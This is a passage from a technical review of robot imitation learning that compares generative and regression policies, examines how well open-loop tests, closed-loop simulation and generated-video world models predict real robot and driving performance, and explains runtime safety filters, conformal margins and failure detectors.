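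The generative policies did more than 5% better than the regression policies on only a handful of tasks. Push-T was not one of them, though researchers had often used it to show the value of sampling. The choice of network mattered much more than the choice between regression and sampling. Pan and colleagues argue that earlier studies compared generative policies on modern networks with regression policies on older ones.

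The remaining gaps were mainly on tasks that need high precision, such as Tool-Hang, in which a simulated robot has to insert and hang parts. Averaged over the three networks, the flow policy succeeded in 78% of Tool-Hang trials and the regression policy in 58%. To test whether disagreement among the human demonstrators caused this gap, the researchers replaced the human demonstrations with ones from a flow policy whose starting noise was always zero, so it always responded the same way to the same observation. With these demonstrations, flow succeeded in 72% of trials and regression in 64%.

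The gap shrank from 20 points to 8, so human variation may explain part of it but cannot explain the remaining 8 points. However, the new demonstrator was itself a flow policy, which might be easier for another flow policy to copy.

Averaging gives a more direct test. If a policy has learned to go left half the time and right half the time, the average of many samples should fail badly. Pan and colleagues compared three ways of choosing an action from the same trained flow policy:

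| Task | Starting noise fixed at zero | One random sample | Average of 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 97% | 97% | 95% |
| Kitchen | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Tool-Hang | 78% | 80% | 76% |

Averaging lowered performance by only two to four points. When the researchers drew many samples in situations that looked ambiguous, the samples formed a single cluster. In Push-T, for example, with the T-shaped block exactly in the middle, all the samples went to the same side.

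A likely reason is that two demonstrations seldom show different actions in almost exactly the same situation, since an observation contains many numbers and a dataset may have only a few hundred demonstrations. A regression policy can then learn to go left when the block is slightly to one side and right when it is slightly to the other. In Kitchen, where the demonstrators completed four household tasks in various orders, regression policies varied the order about as much as flow policies did.

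### A second step without a distribution

If varied demonstrations do not explain the advantage on precise tasks, something else about generative policies must. Pan and colleagues separated three features: learning a distribution, adding noise during training, and computing the action in several steps with a correct answer for each step. They then built a policy with only the last two. It minimises:

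average of (π(o, 0, 0) − a)² + (π(o, 0.9a + 0.1z, 0.9) − a)²

The network's second and third inputs are a draft action and the value of t. The first term of the training loss is ordinary regression. For the second term, the network receives a slightly noisy version of the demonstrated action and must recover the original. If the demonstrated movement is 2 cm and the noise is 0.5 cm, the draft is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.85 cm and the target is 2 cm. When the robot is working, the network makes a first guess from the observation. The program then multiplies that guess by 0.9 and feeds it back to the network for correction. This process uses no random numbers.

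On Tool-Hang, this policy succeeded in 80% of trials, about as often as the flow policy. A version with training noise but only one step succeeded in 54%, as did a version with two steps but no noise. A version given no correct answer for its first step succeeded in 42%. The noise seems to matter because it teaches the network to correct imperfect drafts like those it receives in use.

The researchers also fine-tuned π0 in each way on LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tasks. The table gives success rates for four groups of tasks, with the longest tasks in the last group.

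| Training method | Object | Goal | Spatial | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, squared error | 92.6% | 94.6% | 97.2% | 78.0% |
| Regression, absolute error | 95.2% | 88.0% | 95.8% | 62.4% |
| Flow matching | 97.4% | 95.0% | 95.8% | 81.6% |
| Two-step policy | 95.8% | 95.2% | 97.6% | 82.2% |

Training with absolute error favours the median action over the mean. If 60 demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left (−1) and 40 on the right (+1), the mean is −0.2, which hits the obstacle, but the median is −1. With one network on Tool-Hang, switching to absolute error raised regression's average success from 37% to 65%, while flow's rose from 75% to 84%. On the long LIBERO tasks, the same switch lowered regression's success by almost 16 points, so it does not reliably improve regression.

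The two-step policy can also pick a side. Suppose that 51 demonstrators go right (+1) and 49 go left (−1). The first guess is the mean, 0.02. In a perfectly trained network, the second step turns this into about 0.93, because a guess slightly to the right is much more likely to be a noisy version of +1 than of −1. The policy would hit the obstacle only if the two sides were almost exactly balanced. Its success is therefore weaker evidence than the averaging test that the benchmarks contain no real choices. *OGPO* (2026), a later paper on fine-tuning generative policies, likewise says that learning the mean is enough only if the refinement step brings the action back towards the expert's.

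Pan and colleagues call this tendency manifold adherence. The manifold is the set of actions the expert might plausibly take near the current situation. To measure adherence, they pushed the robot slightly off a demonstrated path and calculated how much of the policy's action could not be made by combining the expert's actions in neighbouring situations.

For example, suppose an expert inserting a peg always moves it straight down, by 1, 2 or 3 mm. If the right movement is 2 mm down, a policy that moves 1.5 mm down has an error of 0.5 mm, but none of it is off the manifold. A policy that moves 2 mm down and 0.1 mm sideways has a much smaller error, but all of it is off the manifold, and the sideways movement may jam the peg. Regression, flow and the two-step policy had similar errors on held-out demonstrations, so an open-loop test would have missed that flow and the two-step policy stayed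 closer to the manifold. Pan and colleagues regard the link between adherence and success as a conjecture and know of no mechanism that explains why the generative policies adhere better.

### One step or several

Two later studies tested large vision-language-action models by changing only how many steps a trained flow policy takes to generate an action. This differs from comparing training methods, because the policy was trained with noise however many steps it takes. But if one step gives roughly the average action, a robot that needs to choose between separate actions should do worse with one step than with several.

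Chen and colleagues found little loss from generating actions in one step instead of ten. π0.5, the successor to π0, succeeded on 95.6% of long LIBERO tasks with one step and 94.2% with ten, although the original π0 fell from 85.6% with ten steps to 82.2% with one. On a real two-armed robot, one step did as well as ten at inserting a battery, better at sealing a bottle and worse at the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. With longer action chunks, several steps did better than one, perhaps because a long movement can be carried out in more ways than a short one.

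Their results also support Pan and colleagues' finding that noise alone is not enough. A small policy trained only on pure noise succeeded on 72.8% of the long tasks, compared with 85.2% for one that also learned from partly cleaned actions. Both generated their actions in one step. A version trained by direct regression did substantially worse on the complex tasks. So the training method can matter even when a policy generates its actions in only one step.

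*When One Step Is Enough* (Sujit, Nunziante and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test on real robots, with 4,800 trials of six models on four kitchen tasks, such as opening an oven. Each trial with one step had a matching trial with several, and the experimenter did not know which was which. Of 24 comparisons, 21 showed no statistically significant difference. Several steps did better in two of the remaining three, and one step did better in the third. For π0.5, the overall success rate was 79.0% with ten steps and 78.5% with one.

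In simulation, two methods counted as equivalent if the difference between them could be shown to be less than three percentage points. By that standard, the methods were equivalent in 23 of 36 comparisons, several steps did better in four, one step did better in two, and seven were inconclusive. Using one step was most clearly worse for smaller models on long tasks.

### Tasks with a real choice

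This could mean that sampling is unnecessary, or that the usual benchmarks rarely need it. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, found evidence for the second explanation. They grouped the action chunks that followed similar observations and estimated how many distinct choices each dataset contained. For chunks of 30 actions, Push-T averaged 1.005 choices per situation, LIBERO 1.027 and Kitchen 1.231.

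They then recorded demonstrations in which a surgical robot could grasp tissue in two ways, and the estimate rose to 2.267. A regression policy averaged the two grasps and never succeeded. One of the generative policies learned only one grasp and still succeeded 85% of the time, so the robot needed to settle on a valid grasp but did not need to reproduce both.

Sampling can also fail when a robot must choose between several valid actions. Datres and colleagues proved that if small changes in the starting noise cause only small changes in the action, a policy cannot give substantial probability to many widely separated actions. To cover them all, it must either switch sharply between them or produce some actions in between. In simulated navigation tasks with 16 valid routes, generative policies found nearly all the routes but succeeded in only 37% to 52% of runs. Regression failed completely,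 even on easier tasks with two and four routes. The policies planned the whole path from one image and could not correct it on the way, so a robot that takes new images as it moves might do better.

Most tasks have choice points only here and there. *MARS Policy*, by Jia, An and colleagues (2026), therefore adds noise mainly where demonstrators differed. It generates each chunk from a mixture:

starting point = (1 − w) × recent actions + w × noise

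A small network sets w between 0 and 1 for each part of the action. To train it, the program finds 20 recordings with similar recent movements and checks how much their next actions vary. If the starting points vary less than those actions, the loss increases. The largest value of w also sets the number of steps, up to ten. The policy might use one step when the robot is crossing open space and eight when it is approaching a junction.

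Jia and colleagues tested the policy on four real tasks with two valid solutions each, such as picking up a cup by its rim or its handle. It improved the average success rate by 16.67% over ordinary flow matching and cut computing time from about 28 milliseconds to 5. Each policy had only 10 or 20 trials per task, so one trial could change a success rate by 5 or 10 percentage points. Unlike the regression policies in Pan and colleagues' study, the deterministic policy in these tests, A2A, starts from the robot's recent actions, so its poor results at choice points do not show how plain regression on the same network would have performed.

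The two sets of findings are compatible. In a simple example with conflicting demonstrations, Pan and colleagues also found that flow learned both actions, while regression produced a useless action between them. The disagreement is about how often robots face such conflicts, and the standard benchmarks cannot show how often they occur in homes or hospitals.

### Collisions, smoothness and repeatability

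Researchers sometimes present the averaging problem as a safety problem. *Hyper-DP3* (2026), for example, mentions "suboptimal or unsafe behaviors" as a result of averaging. *EpiFlow* (2026), a method for learning safe behaviour from recorded data, did badly when its developers replaced flow matching with weighted behaviour cloning, but the replacement also changed how the policy learned from rewards.

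None of the matched comparisons reports collision counts or contact forces among its main results. Jia and colleagues observed A2A getting stuck near obstacles and sometimes hitting them, but did not count the collisions. Sujit and colleagues recorded a failure if the robot ran out of time, did the wrong task or got into a situation it could not recover from. Their success rates therefore do not distinguish a robot that stops short of the oven door from one that pushes against it until someone intervenes.

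Sujit and colleagues measured jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Taking several steps gave smoother motion for two of the smaller models, while taking one step gave marginally smoother motion for every model with more than a billion parameters. They compared only pairs of trials in which both versions succeeded, so the result does not cover sudden movements during failures.

They also measured how much runs varied on a simulated task called Avoiding, which has 24 valid routes. In the table, a variety score of 0 means every successful run took the same route, and 1 means all 24 routes were equally common.

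| Model | Success, several steps | Success, one step | Variety, several steps | Variety, one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | 70.0% | 100.0% | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| X-VLA | 89.5% | 79.0% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| FLOWER | 12.5% | 99.5% | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| π0.5 | 88.5% | 87.0% | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| LAP | 95.0% | 100.0% | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| XR-0 | 83.5% | 91.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 |

Generating actions in one step instead of several reduced variety for five of the six models, usually without reducing success. But the success rates depend heavily on when training stopped. After 40,000 training steps, DiT succeeded more often when it generated actions in several steps (99.5%, against 86.5% with one), and after 50,000 it succeeded more often with one.

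Less variety in its actions makes a robot easier to test and easier for people nearby to anticipate. Suppose one in 200 random samples of starting noise leads a policy to a dangerous action between two safe ones. An engineer who runs 20 trials has a 90% chance of never seeing it. If she fixes the starting noise at zero, as Pan and colleagues did with almost no loss of success, the policy always takes the same action for the same observation. A dangerous action would then recur whenever the robot got that observation, which makes it easier to find in a test but worse if the test misses it. Fixed noise would also disable any failure detector that relies on disagreement between samples.

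Learning more than one route is useful when something blocks the usual one. If a person is standing on the left of the obstacle, a policy that has learned only the left route has no alternative. A policy that has learned both could go right, but only if the person's presence affects its choice of route. If its demonstrations never included a person there, it might still go left half the time.

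## Testing robots by prediction error, trials and generated video

Running a real robot takes time, equipment and a person to reset the scene, so engineers often start with an open-loop test, which measures a policy's prediction error on demonstrations kept out of training. This is the usual way to test a predictive model, but experiments with cars and robot arms show that the error can be a poor guide to what a policy does once it is in control. Researchers have therefore begun to test policies in video-generated worlds.

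### Forecasting a driver and driving a car

nuPlan, a benchmark based on 1,300 hours of recorded driving, tests planners in both ways. The open-loop score measures how closely a planner predicts the human driver's path over the next eight seconds. In the closed-loop test, the planner drives a simulated car for 15 seconds, and its score depends on collisions, progress, comfort and obeying the speed limit. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared planners on 1,118 scenarios. Each score runs from 0 to 100.

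| Planner | How it works | Open-loop | Closed-loop, recorded traffic | Closed-loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Small network that predicts the driver's path | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Urban Driver | Larger network that predicts the driver's path | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| IDM | Rules for following the car in front | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules, plus simulation of 15 possible plans | 42 | 93 | 92 |
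| PDM-Hybrid | PDM-Closed, plus a network that adjusts the later part of the plan | 84 | 93 | 92 |

PDM-Open was the best forecaster, even though its only inputs are the centre line of the route and the car's own recent motion, with nothing about other vehicles or pedestrians. When it drives, its errors build up, and in one example the car leaves the road. IDM, which is over twenty years old, may choose a different lane from the human driver, which lowers its open-loop score but does no harm.

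A planner's open-loop score can rise without the car driving any better. PDM-Hybrid's network doubles the score by changing only the part of the plan more than two seconds ahead. The simulated car's controller uses only the first two seconds, so the car drives exactly as well as it did without the network.

The closed-loop scores have their own bias. PDM-Closed chooses plans with a formula that closely resembles the benchmark's scoring formula. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents nuPlan, warns that the reacting traffic follows rules similar to IDM's, which may give IDM an unfair advantage. But the rule-based planners did about as well in recorded traffic, so this advantage cannot explain most of the gap.

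Distance from the human's path is no better a test for newer systems. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for seven systems in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* and found no significant correlation between this distance and closed-loop driving scores. UniAD had the smallest distance but the second-lowest driving score.

An open-loop test can do better if it checks plans for collisions and progress. The NAVSIM benchmark scores a four-second plan as follows:

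score = no collision × stays on the road × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12

A plan that causes a crash can score zero even if it closely follows the human's path. Across eight systems, the rank correlation between this score and closed-loop driving performance was 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Driving scores reward progress as well as safety, so a good score doesn't show that a car is safe. Across eight systems, progress correlated more strongly with the closed-loop score (0.83) than collision avoidance did (0.45), partly because all eight scored at least 97.8 out of 100 for avoiding collisions. Under one version of the closed-loop rules, hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score for a route by 0.5, and each penalty for driving too slowly multiplies it by 0.7. A car that finishes its route but hits a pedestrian therefore scores 50, one point more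 than a car that finishes without hitting anyone but gets two penalties for slowness.

Prediction error may be more useful for comparing models of the same kind. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), researchers at Waymo trained models of different sizes with the same architecture and training objective. With more computing power, prediction error and closed-loop failures both fell. The researchers had adjusted the models to drive about equally assertively. They also counted progress much faster or slower than the human driver's as a failure, so their closed-loop test also rewarded imitation. An engineer could reasonably use prediction error to check whether a larger version of her planner is an improvement, but not to choose between a neural network and a set of rules.

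### A robot arm that never starts

Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, compared held-out error with success in 930 trials on a real arm that had to put a green ball in a basket. The trials covered ACT, a regression policy, and three generative policies, each trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations. More demonstrations lowered the error and raised the success rate of every policy. But among the policies trained on 200 demonstrations, lower error mostly went with lower success. The policy with the lowest error, a diffusion policy, succeeded in only 3 of 110 trials.

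In 96% of its trials, the diffusion policy never moved the arm from its resting position. The demonstrators had often waited a moment before moving. The correct prediction in those frames is to stay still, so a policy that never moves scores well on them. The held-out data cannot contain a failure to start, because every demonstrator eventually started. Cowling then cut the waiting periods out of the training data, and the policy succeeded in 34 of 70 trials, up from 2 of 40, although the held-out error looked slightly worse.

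Part of the reversed ranking comes from how Cowling measured error. ACT's error covers 100 future steps and the diffusion policy's only 24, and distant steps are harder to predict. The other two policies, SmolVLA and π0.5, allow a fairer comparison because their errors both cover 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations, their held-out errors were nearly equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of trials and π0.5 in 73%. Among trials in which the arm started moving, the success rates were 71% and 73%. Almost all of the gap therefore came from trials in which SmolVLA's arm never started moving, a difference that the held-out errors did not reflect.

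How closely the loss on held-out data tracks errors in a robot's actions depends on the type of policy. ACT's training loss measures error in the action itself, so engineers can use it on held-out data to decide when to stop training. A generative policy's loss measures how well the network removes noise from a demonstrated action, averaged over all noise levels. For the diffusion policy and SmolVLA, this loss on held-out data rose to between two and five times its starting value during training, while the error of the actions they produced stayed level or fell by up to 29%.

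Cowling's explanation is that the network learns to pull any noisy action towards actions it has memorised. On an unseen demonstration, this correction is wrong at many noise levels, but the full denoising process still ends at a suitable action. Stopping at the lowest held-out loss would have ended training a tenth of the way through. For generative policies, the error of the finished action is a better measure than held-out loss.

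The study covers one task and one arm, in a room dimmer than the one where the demonstrators worked. The diffusion policy started in 2 of 50 trials in dim light and 16 of 50 in brighter light. A held-out set recorded in the original light would not reveal the failures to start in dim light either.

Some of the weakness comes from averaging error over moments when precision hardly matters. A robot can carry a bottle across a table along many paths, but it has to grasp the neck precisely. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to mark the parts of each demonstration where precision matters, such as grasping and inserting, and measures error only there. Across 27 policies in simulation, the rank correlation between error and success strengthened from −0.61 to −0.87, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with higher success. On tasks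 that weren't in the training data, it was only −0.69. Like any open-loop test, the method can penalise a good solution that no demonstrator used.

Closed-loop simulation avoids that problem by letting the policy act. Gao and colleagues cite a test of six versions of a robot policy in which low action error had an average correlation of 0.31 with success on the real robot. Results from a simulator adjusted to look like the real scenes had a correlation of 0.92. But someone has to build each object in such a simulator, and cloth and liquids are hard to simulate.

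### A video generator as the test environment

A video generator can produce a new scene from an edited photograph. In December 2025, the Gemini Robotics Team (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, used Google DeepMind's Veo 2 in this way. They trained it further on robot recordings, so that it could predict what a robot's cameras would show after a given sequence of movements. Each test works as follows:

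1. The policy receives an instruction and the first images from the robot's four cameras.
2. It returns a sequence of movements.
3. Veo generates the images that the four cameras would record during those movements.
4. The policy receives the generated images and chooses its next movements, until eight seconds of video are complete.
5. A person watches the video and marks it as a success or a failure.

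This is a closed-loop test, although the surroundings exist only as generated video. Both the policy and the test environment are learned models, so either one could cause a failure in the video.

To check the results, the team ran more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots. They tested eight versions of a vision-language-action policy on five tasks, such as putting grapes into a compartment of a box. For familiar scenes, they used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, including some instructions that were misspelled, reworded or in another language.

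The team used the mean maximum rank violation to measure how well the generated tests ranked the policies. For each policy, they took the largest difference in real success between it and any other policy that the test wrongly ranked above or below it. They then averaged these differences over all policies.

For example, policy A might succeed in 80% of real trials and policy B in 60%. If the generated tests predict 50% for A and 40% for B, the violation is 0 because the order is right, even though both predictions are far too low. If they predict 40% for A and 50% for B, the order is wrong, and the violation for each policy is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20, so the average is also 0.20. If the real success rates were 80% and 79%, the same mistake would give an average violation of only 0.01.

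In familiar scenes, the generated tests ranked the eight versions accurately, and predicted success rates correlated strongly with real ones. However, the predicted rates were lower than the real rates, so an engineer could use them to choose the best version but not to estimate how often it would work.

The team then used an image editor to make the scenes less familiar, adding a coloured cloth, a small toy, a large toy or a new object for the robot to handle, and built matching scenes in the laboratory. For the policy that did best in familiar scenes, the generated tests correctly predicted that the toys would matter least and a new object most. The rank violation was 0.06 and the correlation 0.86, but these figures compare only four kinds of change. With four points, unrelated results that followed a bell curve would produce a correlation of 0.86 or more about 7% of the time.

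The team also compared five policies within each kind of change. The predictions correlated strongly with real success for new backgrounds and added toys. With new objects, all the policies did badly, so they were harder to rank. The videos still helped explain failures, such as the robot reaching for a more familiar banana when the instruction was to put a pink brush in a bowl.

The safety tests used scenes that would be risky to set up with real people and objects. A language model helped select scenes with a hazard and an ambiguous request, where the danger depended on what the robot did. In one, the robot was told, "Quick, grab the red block!" while a person's hand was near the block. The generated video showed the gripper touching the hand as it reached. In another, the robot closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors, which could have broken the screen. When the team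 recreated these scenes with props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

Those replications are good evidence that generated video can reveal a real hazard before anyone gets hurt. But the team described examples without reporting how many predicted hazards failed to occur on the real robot, or how many real hazards the videos missed.

The Gemini Robotics Team also report that Veo has trouble with contact, especially with small objects. In one video, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling something else. The team add that eight-second videos are too short for many household jobs, that people had to score the videos, and that generating videos more efficiently would allow larger tests. The contact problem is especially serious for safety, since most injuries an arm could cause involve contact. A video may show a gripper touching a hand, but not how hard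 the gripper presses.

### Realistic video and physical accuracy

Viewers can easily overestimate how accurate a generated video is. In *Physion-Eval* (2026), experts compared videos from five generators with real recordings of physical processes. They found at least one visible physical error in 83.3% of the generated videos shown from an observer's viewpoint and 93.5% of those shown from the viewpoint of the person acting. The scenes were chosen because the physics mattered, so the rates would probably be lower for ordinary footage. *PVBench* (2026) describes overall judgements by vision-language models as too coarse, and so measures 46 aspects of generated video, including whether objects move plausibly and obey conservation laws.

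Both benchmarks cover general video generators. A world model for robots can have a more specific fault, which is failing to distinguish good actions from bad ones. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered the actions in successful demonstrations, for example by loosening the grip, and ran them to see which ones failed. They then had world models predict the results. On one set of simulated tasks, a model given extra training on ordinary data scored about 80% of the failed actions as successes.

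As in the example with two drawers, recordings of failures help correct this. When Xu and colleagues added the verified failures to the training data, the share of wrongly optimistic scores fell to 30%. In tests with a real arm, a similar measure fell from 90% to 33%. But on the simulated tasks, the share of successful actions that the model wrongly predicted would fail rose from 31% to 38%. This increase matters because a test environment that predicted failure more often for every action would look safer without being more accurate.

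*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared robot policies' failures in seven world models with the same policies' failures in a conventional simulator. Across five policies, success rates in the best world model correlated with those in the simulator at 0.60, but the stages of the task at which the policies failed correlated at only 0.05. When the simulator runs were repeated, their results correlated with the original runs at 0.94 for success rates and 0.90 for failure stages, so chance accounts for little of the mismatch between the world model and the simulator.

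In one task, a policy had to arrange blocks by size. It failed while grasping the small block in 66% of reference runs, but in only 6% of runs in a world model called DreamDojo, where most failures came later. An engineer who relied on the generated runs would try to improve the wrong movement.

The researchers also looked for small changes that made a policy much less reliable. Turning a bottle by another 20 degrees lowered one policy's success from 100% to 0%. Four world models predicted an increase, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points. Across 60 such changes, 95.2% of the models' predictions understated the difference in success. The researchers had selected cases with large differences, so any imperfect model would probably understate some of them, but repeated reference runs reproduced the differences almost exactly. A robot could therefore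 look dependable in these generated worlds and still fail after a small change.

Some recent systems match real success rates much more closely. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes a world model whose predicted success rates for six policies correlated at 0.98 with the real ones, over 540 evaluations. But the model was given each policy's actions along with the first image, so the policies did not have to react to generated images. *ProWorld* (2026) tested policies in a closed loop, where they do have to react, and also predicted the joint readings that a policy receives. After training on simulated failures, it reached a correlation of 0.95 across three policies and four tasks.

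These correlations depend on which policies the researchers compare. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that a world model adjusted to familiar policies may misjudge a policy that reaches new situations or exploits an error in the video. A high correlation is also easier to get when some policies are much better than others. The direction of the error varies too. Veo underestimated success, while *GigaWorld-1* (2026) reports both overestimates and underestimates, depending on the world model and the part of the task.

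Automatic scoring adds another source of error. In *RoboWorld* (2026), a language model that scored the videos sometimes gave top marks for unfinished tasks in which the scene had hardly changed. Such a model might also miss a brief collision.

### Why a correct ranking gives no accident rate

*Robotic Video World Models* (2026) argues that generated tests are useful for ranking policies even when their success rates are wrong. That is reasonable for an engineer deciding which policy to improve, but she can't tell from a ranking whether the best policy is safe enough to use near people.

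One robot policy could succeed in 90% of trials and injure someone in 1 trial out of 1,000, while another succeeds in 80% and injures someone in 1 out of 100,000. Even a test that ranked policies perfectly by success rate would put the more dangerous one first. Ranking them by injury rate would require enough trials to observe injuries.

If the true accident rate is p, the probability of seeing no accident in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 1,600 trials, this probability is 5% when p is about one in 530, so a robot that had no accidents in those trials could still plausibly have a rate just below that. At one in 530, a home robot that did 100 tasks a day would have an accident about every five days. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 trials without an accident.

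A computer could generate that many videos, but they would measure how often accidents happen in the model's videos, which may differ from the real rate. If the real rate were one in 100,000 and the model wrongly showed a collision once in every 1,000 videos, a million videos would contain about 1,000 false collisions and 10 realistic ones, making the estimate about 100 times too high. If the model instead turned half of all real collisions into near misses and made no other mistakes, the estimate would be half the true rate. Generating more videos would not correct either error. An engineer would need reliable evidence about real accidents, which she lacked to begin with.

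Generated tests are therefore better for finding hazards than for estimating how often they occur. One replicated case of a gripper touching a hand is enough to justify changing the robot. But the share of unsafe runs in the Veo study would not be an accident rate, because the team chose scenes for their hazards.

Developers of automated vehicles face the same difficulty. The listed uses of GAIA-3, a world model from the driving company Wayve, include evaluating driving policies. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* also describes OmniDreams, which generates what the car's sensors would record while a simulator called AlpaSim handles the traffic and physics. The simulator can calculate from the vehicles' positions whether two of them collided, so nobody has to judge it from a video. The test can still give the wrong result if the generated images are inaccurate.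 For example, if they make a pedestrian at night easier to see than a real camera would, the real car may fail to brake in time even though the simulated one did.

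## Safeguards that act while the robot runs

No practical number of tests can rule out rare accidents, so engineers also add safeguards that work while the robot is moving. Some change a dangerous command before it reaches the motors. Others raise an alarm so that the robot stops or a person takes over. *Generative AI Agents in Autonomous Machines* (Jabbour and Janapa Reddi, 2024) lists a lack of formal guarantees among the problems that generative models bring to robots and vehicles, but a regression policy built from a large neural network usually has none either. If a safeguard outside the policy can provide a formal guarantee for both kinds, it matters much less whether the policy is generative or predictive.

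### Limiting how fast a robot approaches a person

A safety filter receives the policy's proposed command and changes it if it would break a stated limit. Engineers often build the filter from a control barrier function, a number h that is positive while the robot respects the limit and zero at the edge. For a robot that must stay at least 0.2 m from a person:

h = distance − 0.2 m

If the filter only required h to be positive, the robot could rush towards the person and brake too late. The filter therefore limits how fast h may fall:

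rate of change of h ≥ −γ × h

The engineer chooses γ. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) uses this linear form of the rule. With γ = 1 per second, a robot that always moves as fast as the rule allows would reduce h from 0.8 m to 0.29 m after one second and 0.11 m after two. The robot would keep slowing down, and h would never reach zero.

At a distance of 1.0 m, h is 0.8 m, so the gap may close at up to 0.8 m/s. If the person stands still, the robot may approach at that speed. If the person walks towards the robot at 0.5 m/s, the two speeds add up:

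robot's speed + 0.5 ≤ 0.8

The robot's limit is now 0.3 m/s. If the policy proposes 0.6 m/s, the filter sends 0.3 to the motors, but it passes a proposed 0.2 through unchanged. The robot has to stop at a distance of 0.7 m and back away if it is any closer. If there is a wall behind it, it may have no permitted command.

The calculation uses the proposed speed but not the method that produced it, so the filter works the same way for regression and generative policies. The command can also come from a person. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) applies a filter to a humanoid that an operator steers live, with limits based on what the robot's camera detects. The filter exempts the object the operator has selected, since the robot has to touch it. A household robot would need similar exceptions, because it can't hand someone a mug while keeping 20 cm from their hand.

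The filter depends on a forecast of the person's motion. If it wrongly treated the person as stationary, it would allow 0.8 m/s and the gap would close at 1.3 m/s. Even if the filter continuously recalculated the limit from the true distance, a robot moving at the permitted speed would come closer than the 0.2 m minimum in just under a second. *Can I join you?* (2026) describes a filter for humanoids that holds another robot's last observed position fixed until the next update. The paper therefore calls the filter a safety intervention and not a guarantee against collisions.

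Simulated tests can hide this dependence. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) compares a filter that uses the robot's own observations with two filters that receive the person's exact position from the simulator, information that no real robot has.

Some limits, such as not spilling the contents of a bag, are hard to write as a distance, so engineers train a filter to detect danger from camera images. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a diffusion policy spilled the bag when it ran without a filter. One learned filter prevented the spill but also stopped the robot from lifting the bag. Such filters can be inaccurate when a policy reaches situations unlike those in their training data, which could happen with either type of policy.

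One kind of filter does require a generative policy. *CrossSafe* (2026) describes EmbodiSteer, which corrects a diffusion policy's draft action at every denoising step, using the robot's geometry and a penalty for collisions with any part of its body. The remaining steps may then turn the corrected draft into a smooth movement. An ordinary regression policy produces no drafts, so a filter would have to correct its finished action.

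### Adding a margin for forecasting errors

The filter needs a margin for errors in its forecast of the person's speed. Conformal prediction is one way to calculate that margin from past errors.

Suppose an engineer records 19 encounters between the robot and a person. For each, she notes the largest amount by which the forecast underestimated the person's approach speed. She sorts the 19 errors from smallest to largest, and the 18th is 0.2 m/s. If the next encounter happens under the same conditions, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is no larger than the 18th old error is therefore at least 18/20, or 90%. In general, for n past errors and a permitted failure rate α, she uses the error at this position, rounded up:

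position = (n + 1) × (1 − α)

A margin of 0.2 m/s raises the approach speed that the filter uses for a person from 0.5 to 0.7 m/s, which lowers the robot's speed limit from 0.3 to 0.1 m/s.

This works for any forecasting model, predictive or generative, because the calculation uses only the model's errors. A poor model gets a wide margin. But the 90% is an average over encounters. If one person in ten is a child, a margin that covers 94% of adults and 50% of children still covers about 90% of people.

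The guarantee also assumes that new encounters resemble the old ones, but the margin itself can make them differ. People may walk more briskly in front of a robot that has become slower and more cautious, which is another case of performative prediction. Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, calls such a change an endogenous distribution shift because the robot's own behaviour causes it.

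For example, suppose the margin needed for 90% coverage is 0.2 m/s plus a quarter of whatever margin the robot already uses. The engineer starts with 0.2, finds she now needs 0.25, then about 0.263, and the margin settles at about 0.267. The robot may then approach at only 0.03 m/s. If people reacted so strongly that every increase called for an even larger one, no margin would be enough. Binny proposes recalibrating repeatedly in this way and gives conditions under which the process settles. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) also bounds how far each change of policy can shift people's behaviour, which preserves a safety guarantee between updates. Both approaches rely on assumptions about how strongly people react, which an engineer may not know before the robot operates around them.

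### Detecting a policy that is failing

A robot can stay within every distance limit and still drop a glass, so failure detectors monitor its policy for signs that the task is going wrong.

In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) built an early detector of erratic behavior in diffusion policies. These policies predict a chunk of actions, carry out the first part and predict again, so successive chunks overlap. At each prediction, the detector samples many chunks and compares them with the previous set where the two overlap in time. If half the samples pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right both times, the sets agree, even though individual samples differ. If nearly all go left the first time and right the next, the policy is behaving erratically. The detector adds up the differences during a run and raises an alarm when the total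 passes a threshold calculated from successful runs using conformal prediction.

This detector misses failures in which the policy's actions are consistent but wrong. Agia and colleagues therefore added a vision-language model that checks video of the robot for progress on the task. They tested both methods on a real robot pushing a chair, in 10 successful and 10 failed runs. The first detector, which compares samples, caught eight failures with one false alarm. The vision-language model caught nine with no false alarms, and together they caught all ten with one false alarm. The vision-language model took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is too slow to prevent a sudden collision.

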